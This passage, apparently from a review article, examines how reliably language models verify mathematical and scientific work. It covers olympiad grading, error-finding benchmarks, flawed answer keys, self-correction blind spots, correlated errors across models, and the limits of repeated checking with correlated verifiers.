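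Competition graders also have to judge how much an error matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people insert errors into official-style reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each solution's errors should lose it a certain number of points. This gave 48 flawed solutions, each with a human grade from 0 to 7. The study measured how well 20 models agreed with the human grades, using quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and this version penalises a three-point disagreement nine times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

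Agreement between two human experts was 0.76. The models that graded in the usual ways stayed below 0.70, even when they had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best model reached only 0.53 without these aids. Grading without them is closer to checking a new derivation, which has no reference solution.

The models also tended to grade too generously. The study gives detailed results for four of them, each using the reference solution and taking the most common of 16 grades. On average, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.15 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few. Six problems are a small sample, though, and a grader that misunderstands one of them will misgrade every solution to it.

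### Errors in whole papers

A verifier checking a full paper does not know which page contains an error, or whether there is one. The 2025 benchmark SPOT tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. According to *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the errors, while the other models found almost none. Only 6.1% of the errors o3 reported matched a known one. Repeated runs of the same model rarely found the same errors.

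The 6.1% figure may be too low, because a report that matches no known error can still be right. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests verifiers on 100 mathematics papers with author-corrected errors, makes the same point about the reports it counts as false alarms.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) created new errors instead of relying on known ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages in papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference so that a key claim no longer held, and filtered out trivial changes. This produced 713 paper-error pairs. They then had five models list the passages most likely to contain the error.

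| Model | Error among its top 3 passages | Error among its top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Someone who read only the ten passages GPT-5 selected in each paper would miss the inserted error in six out of ten papers. Two of the five models tested had also written the inserted errors, which complicates the ranking.

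It is unclear how closely inserted errors resemble real ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, warns that inserted errors can be esoteric or unnatural. Ospanov and colleagues found that models graded solutions somewhat more accurately when a model, rather than a human, had inserted the errors, so the errors in a benchmark like FLAWS may be easier to find than real ones.

Benchmarks of real errors have a different bias, because they contain only errors that somebody noticed. If models and human readers both overlook a certain kind of error, it never enters the benchmark, so missing it does not lower the verifier's score.

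### What mathematicians find with newer models

By the autumn of 2026, mathematicians were using much stronger models to check published work. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his areas of interest. It reported a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, where GPT-5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem contained an incorrect description of the kernels of certain maps. His co-author had found the same problem a few months earlier, and the theorem still seems to hold.

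This is far better than the 6.1% of reports that matched a known error in SPOT, although five out of five is a small sample. Even if only 55% of such reports were right, five in a row would be correct about one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez values how quickly he can check a report. If someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in minutes. He also says he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, so his experience provides no estimate of the false-acceptance rate.

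*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives examples of the newest models missing errors. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed a number-theory paper on the Manin constant for 12 rounds and found no error. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests the proposals, then found one, although it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Running on GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had missed in each of 11 preprints that OpenAI had released.

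Liu works on these tools and says that the notes are biased. A few selected cases also cannot show how often frontier models miss errors. But the Manin case shows that many rounds of review by the newest models can end with no objections even though an error remains, and that a better procedure can matter more than a newer model.

### Why fewer reported errors can mislead

Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich took part in the largest of these efforts and summarises it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). His team had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, and search for explicit counterexamples. It then had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity. An error was "major" if a central claim needed reworking.

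Major errors appeared in 39 of 656 papers (5.95%) from January 2025 to July 2026, and in two of 137 papers (1.46%) from August and September 2026. Two is a small number, but at the earlier rate one would expect about eight, and two or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time, so something probably changed. The share of papers without any counterexample also rose, from 36% to 61%.

Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that part of the effect may come from partly AI-generated papers, since a model may have a harder time finding errors in an AI-generated argument. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged AI use. If the first explanation is right, fewer of the errors that models can find remain in those authors' papers, but neither explanation gives reason to expect fewer of the errors that models miss.

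Suppose 60 in every 1,000 papers contain a major error that the model can find, and another 60 contain one that it can't. The first number follows roughly from Gehrunger's figures, but the second is invented because nobody knows the true number.

| Situation | Papers with an error the model finds | Papers with an error it misses | Reported rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI check before posting | 60 | 60 | 6% | 12% |
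| Authors check with AI and fix what it finds | 15 | 60 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| The same, but AI-written arguments double the hidden errors | 15 | 120 | 1.5% | 13.5% |

The reported rate falls by three quarters in both of the last two rows, but the papers become more reliable in one and slightly less reliable in the other. A second AI review of the same papers could not distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in errors that the model misses. Distinguishing them would require a different kind of check, such as having experts carefully read a random sample of the papers.

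Searching for counterexamples also misses errors in the proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample. The published proof in Castillo-Ramirez's 2023 paper contains a mistake, but if the theorem is true, this search would have missed the mistake.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most of these studies compare the verifier with an answer key or an expert's label, and those can be wrong too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) re-examined six physics benchmarks on which leading models had mostly scored poorly. Experts in the relevant subfields assigned each of 308 apparent model errors to one cause. The question or the reference solution was defective in 194 cases (63%), and the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95 (31%). Only 19 (6%) were real mistakes by the model.

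Some of the grading errors were elementary. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P with a fourth on top. The reference answer was √6P/18, the model answered P/(3√6), and an automatic grader gave the model no credit, although the two expressions are equal. In another case, a question about a model of magnetism did not specify which of two spin conventions it used. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the question had no unique answer.

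After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a benchmark of condensed-matter theory. The two scores in each pair are not strictly comparable, because the experts removed or repaired flawed questions. On four of the six benchmarks, they examined only questions on which the grader had marked every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts wrong, so they could find false rejections but not wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

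The change was larger still on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly scored 32.3% on 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official solutions, so their experts derived their own. The model scored 82.6% against these solutions on 56 of the challenges, before anyone had changed a question. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, so most of the gap must come from how the two evaluations ran the model and judged its answers, rather than from which challenges were selected.

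Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a well-known set of hard mathematics problems, and removed another 12, so the changes affected 42% of the set. An AI-assisted review had earlier flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, so here AI checking helped expose errors that the benchmark's human authors had missed.

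Wrong answer keys distort measurements of verifiers most when the generator is strong. Suppose that 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. If a generator gets 30% of the problems wrong, only about 6% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, but that share rises to about half if the generator gets just 3% wrong. When a verifier correctly accepts one of these answers, the benchmark counts it as a false acceptance. Wrong keys could explain some of the drop from 68% to 17% in *Variation in Verification*, though a great many would be needed to explain all of it. The results for proofs in AdvancedMathBench are less vulnerable to this problem because experts judged each proof individually.

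Some of the models' mistakes in physics were real errors that recurred across attempts. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still got wrong in most of its four attempts. One asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that count the symmetries of diagrams in quantum field theory. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead. In another question, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model applied a centre-of-mass argument to the fragments' landing points in all four attempts. The argument requires the fragments' positions at a single moment, but they can land at different times.

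## Do generators and verifiers overlook the same errors?

Generators and verifiers often overlook the same errors. A model is more likely to accept a wrong answer that it produced itself than a comparable one from another model, and models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. A verifier from another developer still tends to catch some errors that the generator misses when it rechecks its own work. Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, so it is only indirect evidence about long derivations.

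### A model checking its own work

A model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may fail to use knowledge it has. To distinguish these cases, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error and changed only whether it was attributed to the model or the user. In one condition, a wrong answer such as "1 + 1 = 3" appears in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the other, the same words appear in the user's message, and the model begins a new reply.

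Tsui ran 14 open models on 2,047 items, from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics problems. None were reasoning models. The "self-correction blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. This is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error would do so only 28% of the time when it made the error itself, and would leave the other 72% of its errors uncorrected.

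This suggests an easy remedy, which is to start a fresh session and present the derivation as somebody else's. But the errors in this test came from outside the models. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and put those in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may be errors that the models can't recognise wherever they appear, and for those a fresh session is no help. (In Tsui's published example the user's message doesn't ask for a check, so an explicit request might do better.)

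### Lenient in general, or lenient towards itself?

A verifier that accepts its own errors may accept nearly everything. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate this general leniency from leniency specific to a model's own errors. Six open models that can read images each judged wrong answers from all six, using the same prompt in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written the answer. A statistical analysis then estimated how lenient each verifier was in general, how easily each generator's errors got past verifiers in general, and how much the odds of acceptance rose when verifier and generator were the same model.

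All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable ones from other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds are the number of acceptances per rejection. If a verifier accepts half of the comparable wrong answers from other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means 90%. The models also often accepted wrong answers in general, including an average of 71.0% of their own.

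Jin and colleagues also hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of the cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. This figure probably overstates how persistent the errors are, because some questions had only two possible answers, so a second wrong answer to them had to match the first.

The data were medical images with questions about, for example, anatomy or the number of findings. To check such an answer, a model more or less has to read the image again, whereas it can check the solution of an equation by substitution. Five of the models also accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often when the images were everyday ones. The odds ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in mathematics or physics, although the same study design would work there.

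Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks of text tasks, including mathematics. Models gained least from checking their own solutions, and better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers. The gain was negligible for two families of strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, perhaps partly because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error in a finished Qwen3 solution has probably already survived a check by the same model, so another check adds little.

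### One model as prover and verifier

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that writes proofs for research problems. It reports that a model which proves and verifies in a single session tends to accept its own arguments. The developers' earliest attempts used separate calls to the same model, so the verifier could not see the prover's working, but it still often missed subtle flaws. The paper gives no error counts for these attempts.

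Their finished system is evidence to the contrary. It also used GPT-5.5 as both generator and verifier and showed the verifier only the problem and the proof, but the verifier now checked the citations and overall structure before the individual steps. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 acceptances.

Even if the 17 proofs were independent, this record would be compatible with up to about 16% of accepted proofs being wrong. They probably were not independent, since QED solved only five of the 18 research projects it attempted. A very strict verifier can also have a clean record, and we can't tell from the 17 acceptances how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. Still, the result shows that a check can be useful even when the same model generates and verifies the proofs.

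### When different models are wrong together

A verifier from another company can still miss the generator's errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, describes a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split an argument into cases but dealt with only one. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, used as a verifier, passed both steps, while human annotators caught both gaps. These examples don't establish that the models share a blind spot, because verifiers in this test passed the vast majority of steps, right or wrong.

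*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It compares every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models in a pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

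Pairs from the same company agreed more, as did pairs with the same base architecture, and each factor raised agreement by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face data. Accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the models. A match that close suggests a common origin, and a user who chose these two models because their names differed would have gained almost no independent check.

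This kind of agreement misleads a verifier that checks answers by solving the problem itself. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company.

### What answer options do to the numbers

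Multiple-choice tests make models look more alike than they are, partly because they offer so few wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree. Chance also explains part of the difference between the two leaderboards. On Helm, models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. That excess of 26.7 percentage points is 40% of the maximum possible. The corresponding figure for the Hugging Face data is 34%, so the two results are closer than the raw agreement rates of 60% and 42% suggest.

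Subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove the whole effect, because models that make different mistakes can still be led to the same option. Suppose a question about the acceleration of the rolling sphere offers 2.9, 3.5, 4.9 and 9.8 m/s². One model makes a slip and gets 2.8, while another makes an unrelated slip and gets 3.0. Both choose 2.9, so they are recorded as giving the same wrong answer, even though their answers would have differed in written derivations.

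Wrong answer keys could also make accurate models' errors look more alike than they are. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and two good models both give the true answer to those 30 questions. The test marks both models wrong on those 30 and on 50 others, where they choose independently among three wrong options. They then agree on about 47 of the 80 questions, or 58%. Two weaker models that also get those 30 right, but are both marked wrong on 300 questions in total, agree on only 40% if they choose independently on the other 270. The better pair appears to share more errors, although neither pair shares real errors more often than chance would predict. This effect may not explain the whole trend, and its size would depend on the quality of the keys.

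### A measure that corrects for chance

Raw agreement over a whole test is even less informative, since two good models agree mostly because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose a measure called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement":

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

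Chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. With accuracies a and b and n answer options, it is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1).

The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second is the probability that both choose the same wrong option. As with the kappa for olympiad graders, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Where possible, CAPA uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of only its top choice. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and another splits 49 to 51, they then count as similar, although their top choices differ.

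In a hypothetical example, two pairs of models answer 1,000 four-option questions. Each model in the first pair is right 90% of the time, and each model in the second is right 50% of the time.

| | Two 90% models | Two 50% models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 830 | 350 |
| Same wrong answer | 20 | 250 |
| Different wrong answers | 10 | 100 |
| Only one right | 140 | 300 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 60% |
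| Chance agreement | 81.3% | 33.3% |
| κ | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The more accurate pair of models agrees more often, but mostly because both models give correct answers. After correcting for this, the weaker pair is twice as similar as the accurate pair.

However, checking can be poor even when κ is low. Suppose one of the 90% models, a pair with a κ of only 0.20, verifies the other by solving each question and comparing answers. The generator is wrong 100 times, and 20 of those answers match the verifier's, so the false-acceptance rate is 20%. With independent errors it would be about 3%, or one-sixth as high.

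Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Question difficulty was probably not the main reason, because the models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

In a separate test, nine AI judges graded written answers from other models without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% against 41%. These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that establishing a cause would require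 a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

### Evidence that a different model helps

Some of a model's most persistent errors are specific to that model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent errors, meaning wrong answers that a model repeated, in meaning if not in wording, in all 15 further samples. Sampling more answers from the same model can't expose such errors. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Yet when Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong about a question, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

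This is compatible with the 60% on Helm because the two figures have different denominators. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted all the consistent errors of one model, including those on questions that the other got right. For example, the two 90% models in the table above gave the same answer on 67% of the questions they both missed, but the verifier shared only 20% of the generator's errors. The second figure matters more for a verifier because it measures how many of the generator's mistakes would get through. The 9.6% may still be too optimistic, since it leaves out cases where Llama made the same error only some of the time, and Llama was also the much larger model.

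A second model can detect an error without writing its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a verifier read the generator's answer and measured how improbable the words were under the verifier. They scored this measure by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the measure averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty, and the benefit did not depend on the verifier being more capable. The benefit was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems with written-out solutions, where the measure scored 0.65 to 0.70 in four reported pairs and the generator's uncertainty scored 0.56 to 0.66. All the models had at most eight billion parameters, which makes them weak by current standards.

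Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of a second model as it read the answer. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the same kind of score was 0.825 with the generator's activations alone. Adding activations from a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.836 when that model was from the same family and 0.845 when it was from a different one. With models of about 70 billion parameters, the scores were 0.869 and 0.879, respectively. In this comparison, using a second model from a different family helped a little, and using a larger one helped more.

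Differences in ability may also explain part of Lu and colleagues' main result, that verifiers from another family gave the largest gains. They averaged each verifier's results over all the generators from other families. A strong model that checks itself faces a strong generator, but many of the generators from other families are weaker and make errors that are easier to catch. Their analysis of 108 pairs of models from different families points more directly to similarity, because verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' written solutions were more alike. The gains were also larger for mathematics and logic than for factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

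### The cross-model review experiment

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of longer texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten software tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and each contained five planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in 900 sessions.

One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Of the 85 errors, 35 (41.2%) appeared in both the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews. Across all runs, two Claude reviews shared 52.2% of their findings on average, while Claude and a model from another company shared 37% to 46%.

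The two models' misses were nevertheless correlated. Of the 150 errors, Claude found 56 in its review and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but both missed 65. Some of the errors may simply have been harder for any reviewer to find.

The comparison also doesn't show whether adding GPT-5.4 helps because it differs from Claude or because it is a better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the experiment gives good reason to replace one of two Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review, but little reason to prefer a mixed pair to two GPT-5.4 reviews.

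A verifier with different blind spots can also add false rejections of its own. By Song's keyword count, 9.4% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models reflected the reviewing model's own training, and most of these claimed that real features or tools didn't exist.

The numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. Song worked alone, and an automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found. The matcher compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors they found. Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the raw output. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline result uses the best run.

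The larger problem with using these errors to study shared blind spots is that Claude inserted them on purpose, according to Song's logs. Tsui's results suggest that this matters a great deal, since models recognised many inserted errors but very few of their own natural ones.

### Where shared errors might come from

In the hidden-answer test in Verification Mirage, models repeated most of their errors even when they saw no proposed answer. This suggests that deferring to the text under review is not the main cause of verifiers' errors, at least for medical images. Song's data support the same conclusion, since reviewing in a fresh session was only slightly better than reviewing in the conversation that had produced the text, and the difference was not statistically significant.

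Similar training methods have somewhat more support as an explanation. Tsui found that common fine-tuning datasets, the examples that teach a model how to respond, contain almost no self-correction. The typical example has none of the words that usually begin a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example has 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and just adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. These experiments test a cause, but only for errors that a model can already recognise in someone else's text.

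The evidence on whether training causes models from different companies to share errors is only correlational. Goel and colleagues found that models become more similar as their accuracy rises, and that this trend is stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after training for reasoning, and found that the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers but were better at verifying answers from other model families. If all companies' training methods made their models alike, we would expect verification across families to get worse too.

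Fluent style could also make a verifier more likely to accept a flawed derivation, especially when the style resembles the verifier's own. Lu and colleagues' similarity results are consistent with this, but their score reflects both wording and content, so a high score may only mean that both models made the same mistake. None of these experiments held an error fixed while changing the style around it.

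Shared training text is perhaps the most natural explanation for shared errors. Models that have read the same books and websites may have learned the same misconceptions, or may use the same textbook default in a problem where it doesn't apply. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) lists shared training text among several untested explanations for an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. That correlation is weaker evidence of shared errors than it looks, because the paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), so the same outcome enters both models' errors. If half the questions resolve to yes, two forecasters who independently pick probabilities uniformly at random have errors that correlate at 0.75.

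Spiro also compared the models' biases in five subject areas with those of people who made forecasts before ChatGPT existed. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.87. That is consistent with the models having absorbed human biases from their training text, but five data points are very weak evidence. A cleaner test would train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their mistakes.

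## How much does another check add when errors are shared?

If checks are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a derivation is correct by the same factor, so a few acceptances are close to conclusive. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, each acceptance adds less than the one before. If some errors pass every check, adding checks cannot raise reliability above a fixed limit.

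### Independent checks

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes a probability, is easiest to use with odds, here the number of correct derivations for each wrong one. A generator that is right half the time starts at odds of 1, and odds of 4 mean a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

Let A be the false-acceptance rate and R the false-rejection rate. A check keeps a share 1 − R of the correct derivations and a share A of the wrong ones, so among those that pass,

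new odds = old odds × (1 − R)/A.

If a verifier passes 20% of wrong derivations and 90% of correct ones, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a derivation is correct by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the odds start at 1, they rise to 4.5 (a probability of 82%) after one acceptance, 20.25 (95%) after two and about 91 (99%) after three. This assumes that a check is no more likely to miss an error when an earlier check has missed it.

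To isolate the effect of shared errors, suppose the verifier accepts all correct derivations and 30% of those that contain errors. If the checks are independent, one acceptance raises the probability that a derivation is correct from 50% to 76.9%, two raise it to 91.7%, and ten raise it to 99.9994%.

### When some errors pass more easily than others

In the last calculation, every error had the same 30% chance of passing. Suppose instead that half the errors are obvious and pass 5% of the time, while the other half are subtle and pass 55% of the time. The average is still 30%. The table shows how many of 1,000 wrong derivations would pass repeated checks.

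| Checks passed | Obvious errors left | Subtle errors left | Share of these that the next check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 30% |
| 1 | 25 | 275 | 51% |
| 2 | 1 | 151 | 55% |
| 3 | 0 | 83 | 55% |

Independent checks would have left 90 errors after two rounds, but here about 152 are left.

Let q be the chance that a particular error passes one check, and let a be the average of q over all the generator's errors. Two checks both miss that error with probability q². The variance V of q is the average of (q − a)², which expands to the average of q² minus a². The average chance that both checks miss an error is therefore a² + V.

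V is zero if all errors are equally easy to miss. It is largest if every error either always passes or never does. In that case q² = q, so the average of q² is a, and V = a − a² = a(1 − a). Dividing V by this maximum gives a number ρ between 0 and 1, which is also the ordinary correlation between two verdicts on a wrong derivation. The probability that two checks both miss an error is therefore

a² + ρa(1 − a).

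With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the probability that both checks accept a wrong derivation is 0.09 + 0.063 = 0.153. If half the derivations are correct, a derivation that passes both checks is 1/(1 + 0.153) = 86.7% likely to be correct, compared with 91.7% if the checks' errors were independent.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends this calculation to any number of checks.

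| Checks passed | Reliability if independent | Reliability if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After ten checks, 1.8% of the accepted derivations are wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected if the checks' errors were independent. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Han tested its methods only on synthetic data. The formulas follow from the assumptions, but how well real verifiers fit those assumptions is an open question.

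a and ρ are enough to predict the result of two checks, but the figures for three or more also depend on how common nearly undetectable errors are. Han assumes a smooth spread of values of q (a beta distribution), which includes some errors that pass almost every time. The example with obvious and subtle errors has practically the same a and ρ, but no error passes more than 55% of the time, so ten checks give 99.9%.

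### Errors that no check catches

Suppose that a share u of the generator's errors passes every check. Further checks can remove only the other errors, so the odds that an accepted derivation is correct can't rise above the starting odds divided by u. If u is a tenth and the generator is right half the time, the limit is 10 to 1, or a reliability of 90.9%.

The limit is much lower for a generator that is usually wrong. One that is right 10% of the time starts at odds of 1/9. With the same u, endless checking raises the odds to only 10/9, so about 53% of the accepted derivations are correct.

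This is the purest form of a shared blind spot, and nobody knows how large u is for current models. The error in Liu's number-theory example survived 12 rounds of review, but further rounds might have caught it.

### The errors that survive

Repeated checking changes the mix of errors. In the example above, subtle errors make up half of all errors at the start, 92% of those left after one check, and 99% after two. Each check leaves behind the errors most likely to pass, so the same verifier misses a larger share of them at the next check. In Han's example with ρ = 0.3, the second check misses 51% of the errors that reach it, and the tenth misses 86%.

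The same selection happens when a system keeps regenerating an answer until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues showed that the expected correctness of the accepted attempt converges to the verifier's precision, and Han likewise treats retrying as only using more compute. Both results apply when every attempt has the same chance of being right, but in practice a generator solves some problems easily and others hardly ever.

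In an extreme case, a generator always solves 500 of 1,000 problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem and a verifier that misses 30% of errors, 500 correct and 150 wrong answers pass, so reliability is 77%. If the generator can try up to ten times on each problem and the verdicts on different attempts are independent, a wrong answer passes on 97% of the problems it can't solve. The system then returns 500 correct answers and about 486 wrong ones. Retrying almost cancels the benefit of the check because a rejected answer leads to another attempt instead of removing the problem from the results.

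Training a generator against a verifier has a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. A wrong derivation that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. As a toy model, suppose one round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of output by its chance of acceptance. A generator that produced 1,000 correct derivations, 500 obvious errors and 500 subtle ones would then produce them in the ratio 1,000 to 25 to 275.

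Training raises the generator's accuracy from 50% to 77%, but the share of its errors that the verifier misses also rises, from 30% to 51%. Checking the trained generator's work with the same verifier therefore adds only as much as a second check would, because training has already captured the benefit of the first.

### When further checks do harm

The analysis so far assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work. Real verifiers sometimes do, and they are much more likely to reject some correct derivations than others. GPT-5.5, for example, gave overly strict verdicts in AdvancedMathBench. If a derivation has to pass every check, each extra check is another chance to reject a correct one.

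Han works through a case in which half the derivations are correct at the start. On average, a correct derivation passes a check 67% of the time and a wrong one passes 30% of the time, but both rates vary from derivation to derivation.

| Checks required | Correct derivations that pass all | Wrong derivations that pass all | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 46% | 15% | 75.1% |
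| 5 | 18% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks and then falls. Another check helps only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining correct derivations than of the remaining wrong ones. The sixth check lowers reliability because it accepts 76% of the correct derivations that have passed so far and 78% of the wrong ones. Han chose the numbers so that correct derivations that almost always pass are rarer than errors that almost always pass. If such derivations were more common than such errors, more checks would keep helping.

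Reaching the peak means rejecting 82% of the correct derivations. If the generator can't produce replacements, two checks may be better than five.

If some errors always pass and every correct derivation runs some risk of rejection at each check, adding checks eventually makes the derivations that pass less likely to be correct. Suppose each correct derivation has a 10% chance of failing each check, and a tenth of the wrong ones always pass. Starting from equal numbers of correct and wrong derivations, most of those that pass all 22 checks are wrong.

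### Voting panels

When a panel decides by majority vote, one member's mistake isn't enough to reject a correct derivation. The usual argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows.

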